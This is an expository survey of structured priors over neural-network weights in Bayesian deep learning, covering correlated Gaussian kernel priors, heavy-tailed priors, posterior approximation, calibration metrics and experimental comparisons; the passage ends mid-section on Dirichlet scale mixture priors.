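# Structured priors over neural-network weights in Bayesian deep learning: how they are built and what they change

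## What a prior over network weights does

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of those weights. A Bayesian neural network instead uses a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions from many settings, giving more probable settings more influence. The prior is the distribution a modeller assumes before seeing any data, and the posterior is that distribution updated with the data.

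Almost everyone gives each weight an independent Gaussian (bell curve) prior centred at zero. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trace this default through nearly every branch of the field and find it troubling that researchers so rarely consider anything else. Under a structured prior, weights depend on one another or follow a pattern. For instance, neighbouring weights in an image filter might tend to have similar values. A modeller can specify the pattern by hand, learn it from networks already trained on related data, or take it from a single large pretrained network.

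### Convolutional layers and kernels

Much of the work on structured priors concerns image networks, which usually contain convolutional layers. These layers take in an image as one or more grids of numbers called channels. A colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns a set of input channels into a set of output channels. It has a kernel, a small grid of weights, often 3×3, for each pair of input and output channels. The kernel slides across the input channel, and at each position the layer multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. The layer then adds these results across all the input channels to produce the output channel. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3×3 kernels therefore has 4,096 kernels and 36,864 kernel weights.

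*Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pearce, Foong and Brintrup, 2020) describes a convolutional network as a fully connected one, where every unit has its own weight for every input, with two constraints. Most of the connections are missing, and the rest reuse the same few weights at every position. A convolutional network can therefore represent fewer functions than a fully connected one, but it learns better from a limited supply of images because the constraints suit them. An edge, for example, looks much the same in the top left corner as in the middle. The paper calls these constraints an architectural prior, as distinct from a weight prior, which is a distribution over the values of the weights within the architecture. The two can have similar effects, since a weight prior can make values near zero likely, but the data can still move those weights away from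 zero, whereas the architecture fixes the weights of missing connections at zero.

### Bayes' rule for weights

Write $w$ for all the weights together and $D$ for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels in the training data. The denominator $p(D)$ does not depend on $w$ and only makes the total probability come to one. To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages over the posterior:

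$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size. Practitioners instead draw weight settings from an approximate posterior, run the network once with each, and average the output probabilities.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) point out in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that ordinary training is a crude version of the same calculation, with all of the probability on one setting of the weights. This would matter little if the data determined the weights closely. But modern networks usually have far more weights than their data can determine, so many quite different settings fit the training set about equally well yet give different predictions on new inputs. Averaging those predictions makes the result less confident where they differ, as it should be.

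### The factorised Gaussian prior and weight decay

The default prior is a product of independent Gaussians with mean zero, which is why it is a *factorised* Gaussian prior. When all the variances equal a single number $\tau^2$ it is also isotropic, and its density is

$$p(w)\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

where $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. A common variant lets the variance differ between layers. Pearce and colleagues give the usual recipe, which divides a constant by the number of connections coming into each unit.

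This prior is less exotic than it sounds. Suppose one wants only the single most probable setting under the posterior, the MAP estimate (for *maximum a posteriori*). Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule and dropping constants, the MAP estimate minimises

$$-\log p(D\mid w)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{2\tau^2}$$

The first term is the usual training loss. The second is the penalty on large weights known as L2 regularisation or weight decay. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, use this correspondence to convert between priors and penalties. A prior standard deviation of 1 corresponds to $\lambda=0.5$, and one of 0.1 to $\lambda=50$. Training a network with weight decay by stochastic gradient descent (small repeated adjustments that lower the loss on random batches of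 data) therefore approximately computes a MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior. For that reason, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, use such a network as their non-Bayesian baseline.

The equivalence concerns only the peak of the posterior, but a Bayesian average uses the whole distribution. In many dimensions, most of the probability lies far from the peak. For the layer of 36,864 weights above with $\tau=1$, the prior density is highest where every weight is zero, yet a random draw from the prior almost always has a norm $\lVert w\rVert$ close to 192, the square root of the number of weights. The prior's effect on the network's units also changes with depth. In *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019) proved that under Gaussian weight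 priors the units of the first layer are Gaussian too, but that extreme values become increasingly common among the units of deeper layers.

### One weight: how fast data overrule a prior

The pull between prior and data is easiest to see with a single weight. Give it the prior $N(0,1)$, and suppose that each of $n$ observations equals the true weight plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. If the observations have mean $\bar y$, the negative log posterior is, up to a constant,

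$$\tfrac12 w^2+\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-w)^2$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the estimate

$$\hat w=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar y$$

with posterior variance $1/(n+1)$. The prior acts like one extra observation with the value zero. With one real observation the data get a weight of 0.5, with ten they get 0.91, and with a hundred 0.99, at which point hardly anyone would care what the prior was. Priors matter most when data are few.

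The same calculation shows how much a better prior could help. If the prior mean is $m$ instead of zero, the estimate becomes $(n\bar y+m)/(n+1)$. If the true weight is 2, a prior mean of zero requires 19 observations to bring the average estimate within 0.1 of the truth. A prior mean of 1.8 requires only one, but a prior mean of −2 requires 39, so a badly chosen mean is worse than the default of zero.

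As Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the posterior of a network with millions of weights also concentrates as the data grow without limit. But a large dataset can still constrain any particular weight very little. Kobialka and colleagues show this with a toy network that multiplies its input by $\sum_m w_{1,m}w_{2,m}$, a sum over $M$ pairs of weights. Only the value of that sum affects the output. Even if the data determine it exactly, the spread of each individual weight returns to its prior spread as $M$ grows, and the covariance within each pair shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. They call the general tendency prior conformity. The prior therefore goes on shaping the weights of a big network even with enough data to make it negligible in the one-weight example. This does not imply that it still shapes the predictions, which the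 data determine completely in the toy network.

Wilson and Izmailov argue that the overall scale of the prior quickly loses influence as training data accumulate, and they illustrate this with posterior samples after 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. They say that how strongly the prior correlates a network's outputs for different inputs still matters, even with very large datasets.

### Two kernels with the same density

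A second example shows what the isotropic Gaussian leaves out. Compare two 3×3 kernels:

$$A=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1\\-1&1&-1\\1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Kernel $A$ sums the pixels in a patch with equal weights, which blurs the image. Kernel $B$ is a checkerboard and responds to brightness that alternates from pixel to pixel. On a patch where every pixel is 1, $A$ gives 3 and $B$ gives 1/3.

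Each kernel has nine entries, each with square 1/9, so both kernels have norm 1. The isotropic Gaussian density depends on the weights only through their norm, so it is the same for both kernels, as is the weight decay penalty. More generally, any rotation of the nine-dimensional space of kernels leaves the density unchanged, so all kernels of norm 1 have the same density.

Fortuin and colleagues found strong positive correlations between neighbouring weights in trained kernels, which makes these kernels look much more like $A$ than like $B$. Pearce and colleagues visually compare the first-layer filters of well-known image networks, which have clear edges and colour patches, with random draws from the usual prior, which look like television static. Given enough draws, the usual prior would produce any picture, but it puts nearly all of its probability on kernels that no trained network seems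 to use. The usual prior gives $A$ and $B$ equal density, while a correlated Gaussian prior, under which nearby weights in a kernel tend to have similar values, gives $A$ the higher density.

### Approximating the posterior

A prior affects predictions only through the posterior, which for neural networks is always approximated. Three families of approximation methods are common.

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member $q(w)$ closest to the posterior. It does so by maximising

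$$\mathcal L(q)=\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\Vert\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term is larger when $q$ favours weights that fit the data. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from the prior, which measures how far apart the two are and is zero only when they are identical. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, shows why maximising $\mathcal L(q)$ works even though the true posterior is unknown. The quantity $\log p(D)$ equals $\mathcal L(q)$ plus the divergence of $q$ from the true posterior. Since $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, raising $\mathcal L(q)$ must lower that divergence. The most common choice of family is mean-field, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian. Learning a mean and a variance for each weight doubles the number of quantities to learn compared with learning a single value. A mean-field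 posterior cannot represent correlations between weights. If the prior is correlated, the means can still follow the pattern it favours, but the uncertainty around them stays independent from weight to weight.

Stochastic-gradient MCMC (Markov chain Monte Carlo) produces samples instead of a formula. In its simplest form, Langevin dynamics, each step is

$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\nabla\log p(w\mid D)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,z$$

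where $\epsilon$ is a small step size, $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and a small batch of data supplies an estimate of the gradient. Without the noise this would be ordinary training towards the MAP estimate. With it, the weights keep wandering and visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Gillis and Trappenberg rate such sampling as more faithful to the posterior than variational inference, but expensive and sensitive to its settings. The expense is real. In Fortuin and colleagues' experiments a single chain of samples took 2,700 passes through the training data.

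The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It centers a Gaussian at the MAP estimate and sets the covariance to the inverse of the curvature there, so the distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply. For the single weight above, the curvature is $n+1$ and the approximation is exact. A network's posterior has many separate peaks, and the approximation describes only the region around one of them.

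In their standard forms, all of these methods need the prior's density or its gradient. This makes some kinds of structure harder to use, because some priors are easy to sample from but have no tractable density.

One more dial, the temperature $T$, sits on top of the inference method. Cheng and colleagues and Fortuin and colleagues apply it to the whole posterior:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

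At $T=1$ this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and below 1 it is sharper, or "colder". Wilson and Izmailov raise only the likelihood to the power $1/T$. In the one-weight example with one observation and $T=0.1$, cooling the whole posterior leaves the estimate at $0.5\,\bar y$ and cuts the variance from 0.5 to 0.05. Cooling only the likelihood also reduces the variance, but it weakens the prior's influence too, moving the estimate to about $0.91\,\bar y$, as if there had been ten observations. Predictions from Bayesian networks often improve when $T$ is below 1. This is called the cold posterior effect, and a poor prior is one of several possible explanations for it.

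### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network's most probable label is correct. It doesn't depend on the network's confidence, so a correct label with 51% probability counts the same as one with 99%.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the network's confidence into account. It is the average, over test inputs, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true label, and lower is better. A correct answer given 51% probability scores 0.67, and one given 99% scores 0.01. A network that gives the true label only 1% scores 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can ruin an otherwise good average.

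Calibration asks whether the stated confidence matches how often the network is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ test predictions into bins $B_i$ by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_i\frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_i)-\mathrm{conf}(B_i)\big|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are the accuracy and average confidence within a bin. Suppose 60 out of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right. The first bin is off by 0.1 and the second is spot on, so the ECE is 0.06. The number shifts somewhat with the choice of bins, and a low ECE can coexist with a useless network. With ten equally common classes, giving every image a 10% chance of being each class is perfectly calibrated.

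Out-of-distribution detection tests whether uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data. A typical set-up trains a network on handwritten digits from MNIST, then tests it on a mix of digits and clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. Each image gets an uncertainty score, such as the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random clothing picture scores higher than a random digit. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Valdenegro-Toro's example with these two datasets includes clothing pictures that the network classifies with high confidence.

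### The hopes for structure, and the view that architecture suffices

The independent Gaussian is the standard prior largely because it is convenient. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) attributes its appeal to easy sampling and tractable mathematics, and adds that in a network with so many surplus weights it is hard to tell what the prior implies about the data. Advocates of structured priors hope for three improvements. If the prior already favours the kernels that training tends to find, a network should need fewer examples to learn them, as with the weight that started from 1.8. Its uncertainty estimates should improve, since the average would include fewer networks with implausible weights. It should also behave more sensibly on unusual inputs. Where the training data leave some combination of weights undetermined, the posterior for that combination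 is the same as the prior, and an unusual input can be the first whose prediction depends on it.

Wilson and Izmailov write that a prior over weights "in isolation, has no meaning". It becomes a distribution over functions only when combined with an architecture, and that distribution governs how well a network generalises. A convolutional architecture already builds in strong assumptions about images, so even a vague Gaussian over its weights yields a sensible distribution over functions. Their best evidence comes from untrained convolutional networks with random weights, which can remove noise from photographs and fill in missing parts. Passing CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, through such a network raised the accuracy of a simple pixel-based classifier from 54% to 71%, and adding L2 regularisation gained only another 2%.

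That is good evidence that architecture matters a lot, but much weaker evidence that it is enough on its own, because the comparison is between a random convolutional network and no network at all. Pearce and colleagues compared independent weights with structured ones, in small networks with ordinary non-Bayesian training. Moving from a fully connected to a convolutional network generally helped more than structuring the weights, but structuring the weights usually helped a little on top. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that simple weight priors "can certainly still be improved", but they warn more strongly against forcing a network to imitate a more familiar statistical model, which could remove the biases that make networks useful.

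Kobialka and colleagues also favour the isotropic Gaussian, partly on grounds of symmetry. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, so there is no obvious reason for a prior to treat the units differently. The same is true of channels in a convolutional network, but not of positions inside a kernel, because rearranging the nine positions of a 3×3 kernel changes what it detects. A prior that links neighbouring positions in the same way for every kernel in a layer therefore respects the symmetry between channels just as well as the isotropic Gaussian does.

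## Measuring kernel structure and writing it into a Gaussian prior

To decide which patterns to put into a prior, Fortuin and colleagues trained ordinary networks and measured how the weights in each layer vary together and how often extreme values occur. They picked families of priors with the same features, then ran Bayesian networks with those priors to see whether the predictions improved.

### Statistics of trained weights

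The measurements cover three networks. Two were trained on MNIST. One is a fully connected network with three layers and 100 units in each hidden layer, and the other is a small convolutional network with two 64-channel convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer. The third, ResNet20, was trained ten times on CIFAR-10. It is a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry the input of each block of layers past the block. None of the networks was trained with weight decay, which would have pulled the weights towards the Gaussian shape in question.

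To measure spatial structure, write each 3×3 kernel as a column $k$ of nine numbers. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels supplies $K=4{,}096$ of these. If they average to about zero, the estimate of their covariance is

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}k_i k_i^\top$$

This 9×9 table has an entry for every pair of positions. Independent weights of equal variance would give equal numbers on the diagonal and roughly zero everywhere else. In the MNIST network, neighbouring positions had strong positive correlations in both convolutional layers. Distant positions had negative correlations in the first layer and almost none in the second. ResNet20 had spatial correlations in every layer, and they grew stronger towards the output. The first layer of the fully connected network also had some correlation between the weights of neighbouring pixels, although its architecture does not encode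 which pixels are neighbours. That fits Fortuin and colleagues' suggestion that the correlations arise because natural images are smooth.

They also checked the tails of the weight distributions. In both MNIST networks, very large weights were more common than under a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as $\exp(-|w|/b)$, fit reasonably well. For each layer of ResNet20 they fitted a Student-t distribution, which gets closer to a Gaussian as its degrees-of-freedom parameter $\nu$ grows. The fitted $\nu$ was small in the early layers and much larger in the later ones. One possible reason is that an early filter responds to a small region, so it has a few large weights inside that region and many near zero outside it, while deeper filters cover wider regions.

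### Why channel structure stays hidden

Fortuin and colleagues found no clear correlation between the channels of a convolutional layer, but their method was very unlikely to detect any, because the order of hidden channels is arbitrary. Suppose that in every trained network the 64 channels of some layer formed 32 pairs, with a correlation of −0.9 between the weights of each pair. The pairings would change from one training run to the next. Averaged over many runs, the correlation between any two given channels would be about −0.014, because only 32 of the 2,016 possible pairs are correlated in each run.

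A single network can still show traces of such structure. In the second layer of the fully connected network, large covariances between units were more common than independent Gaussian weights would produce. A prior's covariance matrix can make little use of this, because no one can predict before training which units will covary. Kernel positions keep their identities from run to run. The channels of the first and last layers do too (the red input channel, for example, is always the same one), so the method could in principle have found structure among those channels.

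### The recipe as expectation-maximisation

Fortuin and colleagues describe their procedure as approximate expectation-maximisation with a human in the loop. The standard algorithm alternates between two steps. The E step computes the posterior over the weights under the current prior, whose parameters are $\theta_{t-1}$. The M step then chooses the prior that best fits weights drawn from that posterior:

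$$\theta_t=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{p(w\mid D,\theta_{t-1})}\big[\log p(w\mid\theta)\big]$$

For a zero-mean Gaussian prior on kernels, the M step simply sets the prior covariance to $\hat\Sigma$ above, averaged over the posterior. Fortuin and colleagues went through one round, with ordinary training under a flat prior in place of the E step. For the M step, they looked at the plots and chose a family of distributions.

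The danger is overfitting, because the data shape the prior and then shape the posterior again. In the one-weight example, the prior $N(0,1)$ and $n$ observations give a posterior with precision (the inverse of its variance) $1+n$. If the M step can set any mean and variance, it makes this posterior the new prior. The second round gives precision $1+2n$, and round $t$ gives $1+tn$. After ten rounds each observation has been counted ten times, and the variance keeps shrinking towards zero.

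Kernels are much safer than this because thousands of them share one covariance matrix with 45 free numbers. Fortuin and colleagues also point out that Bayesian neural networks tend to underfit, and that they took only the general shape of the prior from the measurements, without fitting its parameters. That seems a fair defence, but their reported measurements come from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on which they also tested the prior, so their third dataset, FashionMNIST, is the cleaner check.

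### The correlated Gaussian prior

For convolutional layers, Fortuin and colleagues chose a Gaussian prior with mean zero and the following covariance between the weight at position $j$ of kernel $i$ and the weight at position $j'$ of kernel $i'$:

$$\mathrm{cov}(w_{i,j},w_{i',j'})=\begin{cases}\sigma^2\exp\!\big(-d(j,j')/\lambda\big) & \text{if } i=i'\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two positions in pixels, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each weight, and the lengthscale $\lambda$ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. They used $\sigma=\lambda=1$, which gives a correlation of 0.37 for neighbours, 0.24 for diagonal neighbours, 0.14 for positions two apart in the same row, and 0.06 for opposite corners.

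Two neighbouring weights are enough to show what this does. Their correlation is $\rho=e^{-1}\approx0.37$, and the log density at $(w_1,w_2)$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{w_1^2-2\rho w_1w_2+w_2^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}$$

This equals $-1/(1+\rho)\approx-0.73$ at $(1,1)$ and $-1/(1-\rho)\approx-1.58$ at $(1,-1)$. The difference is 0.85, so the prior density is $e^{0.85}\approx2.3$ times as high at the smooth pair as at the alternating one. The isotropic prior gives both pairs the same density.

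For the full 3×3 kernels compared earlier, the same calculation with $\sigma=\lambda=1$ gives the blurring kernel $A$ about 2.5 times the prior density of the checkerboard $B$. Both kernels have norm 1, which is small for nine weights of unit variance. The log of the density ratio grows with the square of the norm, so if the entries are 1 and −1 instead of 1/3 and −1/3, the ratio is about 3,600. The prior therefore favors smooth kernels much more strongly than a correlation of 0.37 might suggest, although a network can still learn a checkerboard from enough data.

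The prior also matches the measurements only roughly. Its formula gives only positive correlations, but distant positions in the first MNIST layer were negatively correlated. It uses the same $\lambda$ for every layer, although the correlations in ResNet20 grew with depth. Each weight's marginal distribution is still Gaussian, so the prior does not capture heavy tails.

### The sampling experiments

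Fortuin and colleagues tested four priors: the isotropic Gaussian, the Laplace, a Student-t with $\nu=3$ and, for convolutional layers, the correlated Gaussian. They trained the fully connected and small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 augmented with randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images.

They sampled with stochastic-gradient MCMC. Each chain ran for 2,700 epochs (passes through the training data), split into 60 cycles of 45. In each cycle the step size started high and fell to zero, which lets the chain move to a new region and then settle there. They added noise only in the last 15 epochs of a cycle and saved the weights after each of the last five. This gave 300 samples per chain, and they discarded the first 50. They ran five chains for every combination of prior, network, dataset and temperature, and the main experiments took about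 10,000 GPU hours.

In fully connected networks, the heavy-tailed priors gave lower error and lower NLL than the Gaussian on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, except for the Student-t on MNIST at low temperatures. The improvement at $T=1$ was considerable, and cooling no longer helped, so the cold posterior effect disappeared or even reversed. The heavy-tailed priors were worse calibrated than the Gaussian on MNIST but better calibrated on FashionMNIST. Their out-of-distribution detection was about the same as the Gaussian's on MNIST and worse on FashionMNIST.

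Convolutional networks gave a different picture. Although their trained weights had heavy tails too, the heavy-tailed priors did worse than the isotropic Gaussian in almost every comparison. So a feature of trained weights does not automatically make a good prior. The correlated Gaussian did better than the isotropic one, but how much better depended on the network and the temperature:

- On **error and NLL** at $T=1$, all the priors were close together, and the correlated prior's gain was small. It stayed small at lower temperatures in the MNIST and FashionMNIST networks. In ResNet20 it became considerable.
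- On **calibration**, the correlated prior was clearly the best of the four in ResNet20 at low temperatures. Cooling itself made calibration worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and better on FashionMNIST.
- On **out-of-distribution detection**, the correlated prior again led clearly in ResNet20 at low temperatures. Cooling helped detection there but hurt it in the smaller convolutional networks.

The correlated prior improved ResNet20 more at low temperatures than at $T=1$, so it made the cold posterior effect larger. Fortuin and colleagues suspect that the ResNet overfits CIFAR-10 at very low temperatures and that the correlated prior reduces this overfitting, but this leaves open what causes the cold posterior effect. At $T=1$, which gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, the correlated prior helps only a little.

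The ranking of the priors held under several changes to the set-up, including prior variances four times larger or smaller and, on MNIST, other activation functions. Nearly all the Bayesian networks, whichever prior they had, also beat ordinary training on NLL, calibration and out-of-distribution detection, though ordinary training was often competitive on error.

#### Did the chains converge?

A comparison of priors depends on the quality of the samples, so Fortuin and colleagues checked theirs with split-$\hat R$, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within each one. It should be close to 1, and a common threshold is 1.01. They computed it on quantities such as the loss because two chains can hold the same network with its units in a different order, which changes the weights but not the loss.

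On the loss, the smaller networks all scored 1.009 or less. ResNet20 did not meet the threshold with any prior:

| ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, no augmentation | 1.115 | 1.115 | 1.125 | 1.109 |
| Log prior, no augmentation | 1.404 | 1.232 | 1.366 | 1.195 |
| Loss, with augmentation | 1.057 | 1.054 | 1.047 | 1.066 |
| Log prior, with augmentation | 1.274 | 1.346 | 1.264 | 1.198 |

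Fortuin and colleagues conclude that the sampler mixes best with the correlated prior in convolutional networks. They treat this as further evidence for the prior because they expect a good prior to make sampling easier. Their measurements without data augmentation support the conclusion. With augmentation, which they used for the main CIFAR-10 results, the correlated prior gives the worst mixing when measured on the loss and the best only when measured on the log prior. The differences are small in both cases, so the mixing results add little evidence for the correlated prior.

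A second diagnostic estimates the sampler's actual temperature. One version matched the intended temperature well, but another often differed from it at low temperatures, where the correlated prior gained the most. Fortuin and colleagues consider the errors too small to change the trends.

#### No winner on regression

The same team also tried the Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t priors on nine small regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark data. At $T=1$, the Student-t had the lowest median squared error on four datasets, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. Cooling never helped. The chains had clearly not converged, with split-$\hat R$ values between 1.5 and 2.5, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. It also didn't test the correlated prior, since these networks have no kernels.

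Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021) released the priors and samplers as a software library, *BNNpriors*. They had not tested it on recurrent networks or on networks with attention, the mechanism behind today's language models.

### The infinite-width argument

Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk (2021) also make a theoretical case for correlated kernels in *Correlated Weights in Infinite Limits of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. As the number of channels goes to infinity, a Bayesian convolutional network with a suitably scaled Gaussian prior becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the outputs for any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The covariance function $C(X,X')$, which gives the covariance between the outputs for inputs $X$ and $X'$, then fully specifies the prior.

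Take a network with one convolutional layer, followed by an output layer with a separate weight for each position in the image. Its covariance function is

$$C(X,X')=\sum_{p,p'} c\big(X_p,X'_{p'}\big)\,\Sigma_{p,p'}$$

where $X_p$ is the patch of image $X$ at position $p$, $c$ measures how similar two patches are, and $\Sigma_{p,p'}$ is the prior covariance between the output weights at positions $p$ and $p'$. If the weights are independent, $\Sigma_{p,p'}$ is zero unless $p=p'$, and the network compares patches only when they are in the same place. Suppose an image contains a single distinctive patch, and a second image contains the same patch three pixels to the right. With independent weights the prior covariance between the two outputs is zero, as far as that patch goes. The infinite network behaves as if it had never shared its weights across positions, and sharing them is the whole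 point of convolution.

The usual remedy is mean pooling, which averages the channel over all positions before the output. This makes every $\Sigma_{p,p'}$ equal, so a patch counts the same wherever it is. Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk showed that correlated weights give priors between independence and mean pooling. With $\Sigma_{p,p'}=\exp(-d(p,p')/\lambda)$, a patch shifted by a distance of 3 contributes $e^{-3/\lambda}$ times as much as it would in its original place. A $\lambda$ near zero gives independence, and a very large $\lambda$ gives pooling. The result also holds for deep networks.

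They tested this on subsets of CIFAR-10 with up to 10,240 images and two deep architectures. Correlated weights in the last layer gave a modest but consistent improvement over pooling, and the improvement grew with the amount of data. The best lengthscale was about 17 in both architectures. With the covariance function they used there, this lengthscale gives a correlation above 0.99 between neighbouring weights and about 0.5 between weights 16 positions apart, so the optimum is fairly close to pooling. In the middle layers, they replaced each pooling step and the 3×3 convolution after it with a correlated 6×6 convolution. This performed clearly better than independent weights but only as well as pooling.

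This evidence supports the general idea more than the particular prior on 3×3 kernels. The only improvement over existing designs came from an output layer that spans the whole image. An infinite network of this kind also cannot learn features, so it cannot make up for what the prior leaves out, whereas a finite network can learn smooth kernels from the data. Given that difference, the small gain in finite networks at $T=1$ is about what one would expect.

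### Linking units through latent coordinates

Channels have no fixed order, so a prior that links them needs some other way of saying which ones belong together. Karaletsos and Bui (2020), in *Hierarchical Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Neural Network Weights*, give every unit a position $z$ in a small latent space. The weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is then a function of the two positions plus noise:

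$$w_{ij}=f(z_i,z_j)+\varepsilon,\qquad f\sim\mathcal{GP}$$

The function $f$ has a Gaussian process prior that makes it smooth, so units with nearby positions get similar weights. The positions are also random, and inferring them from data shows which units resemble each other. Shuffling the units also shuffles their positions and leaves the prior unchanged. There are also far fewer unknowns, since two layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them but only 200 positions.

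In a second version, the weights also depend on the network's input, through another covariance function that the modeller chooses. A periodic one, for example, makes the network's functions roughly periodic. Karaletsos and Bui fitted the models by variational inference and compared them on 100 points from a sine-like curve. The errors below are root mean squared errors, averaged over five runs:

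| Model | Error between training points | Error beyond them | NLL beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian weights, mean-field | 0.17 | 3.51 | 88.12 |
| Independent Gaussian weights, MCMC | 0.12 | 4.34 | 10.98 |
| Latent coordinates only | 0.24 | 2.59 | 5.86 |
| Latent coordinates and periodic input | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.69 |
| Exact Gaussian process, periodic | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.83 |

Linking the weights improved predictions outside the training range but worsened the fit inside it. The large improvement came from specifying in the model that the curve repeats, and a plain Gaussian process given the same information did just as well.

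On MNIST, Karaletsos and Bui used the input-dependent prior in the last layer of a network with 100 hidden units. The network's predictions were more uncertain than those of the alternatives on most kinds of unfamiliar images, as they should be, but not on Gaussian noise. Some of the benefit may come from the inference method, because in these comparisons the new prior was used with its own variational approximation, which is more flexible than mean-field.

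### Heavy tails and shared variances

The heavy-tailed priors are scale mixtures. To draw a weight, one draws a variance at random and then draws the weight from a zero-mean Gaussian with that variance. Exponentially distributed variances give Laplace weights, and inverse-gamma distributed variances give Student-t weights.

Weights remain independent if each has its own randomly drawn variance, but weights that share a variance tend to be large or small together, although their signs are independent. The weights' correlation is zero, so a covariance matrix like the one estimated from the trained kernels would not capture this dependence.

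*Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (Habscheid and Glaubitz, 2026) explains why heavy-tailed weight priors suit functions with sudden jumps. A single unit computing $a\tanh(w(x-\xi))$ rises from $-a$ to $a$ around the point $\xi$, more steeply as $w$ grows. A function that is mostly smooth with a few jumps therefore needs a few very large weights and many small ones. Under a standard Gaussian, the log density at $w=10$ is 50 lower than at $w=0$, while under a standard Cauchy (the Student-t with $\nu=1$) it is only 4.6 lower. In very wide networks, jumps survive only if the prior has infinite variance, which is true of the Cauchy but not of the Laplace or the Student-t with $\nu=3$.

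Habscheid and Glaubitz also share one variance between a unit's incoming weights and its bias (the constant it adds to its input). With one input, a unit with weight $w$ and bias $b$ jumps at $-b/w$. If the bias is independent, nearly all units with very large weights jump close to zero, but sharing the variance spreads the jumps out. On denoising, deblurring and a problem with shock waves, their networks gave more accurate average predictions than networks with Gaussian or Cauchy priors and were less overconfident. These results come from ensembles of MAP estimates rather than posterior samples.

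Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, study the infinite-width limit when all the weights leaving a unit share a random variance. With independent Gaussian weights, the outputs of an infinitely wide network are independent, so learning about one doesn't help predict the others. Shared variances keep the outputs dependent. For regression with Gaussian noise, they prove that the posterior is then a mixture of Gaussians, and they illustrate the result with simulations.

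Two other recent priors divide up a total variance. In *Feature Preserving Shrinkage on Bayesian Neural Networks via the R2D2 Prior*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) place a distribution on the share of variance that a layer explains, then divide the resulting variance among the layer's weights. The prior concentrates probability near zero but has heavy tails, so it can shrink useless weights without shrinking important ones too much. On natural and medical images, they report better predictions and uncertainty estimates than with earlier priors. They apply the prior to convolutional layers, but it treats all weights in a layer alike, regardless of which positions are neighbours.

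*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* gives each hidden unit its own budget. The weight from input $k$ to unit $j$ has the prior

$$w_{jk}\sim N\big(0,\ \tau^2\lambda_j^2\,\xi_{jk}\big),\qquad \sum_k \xi_{jk}=1$$

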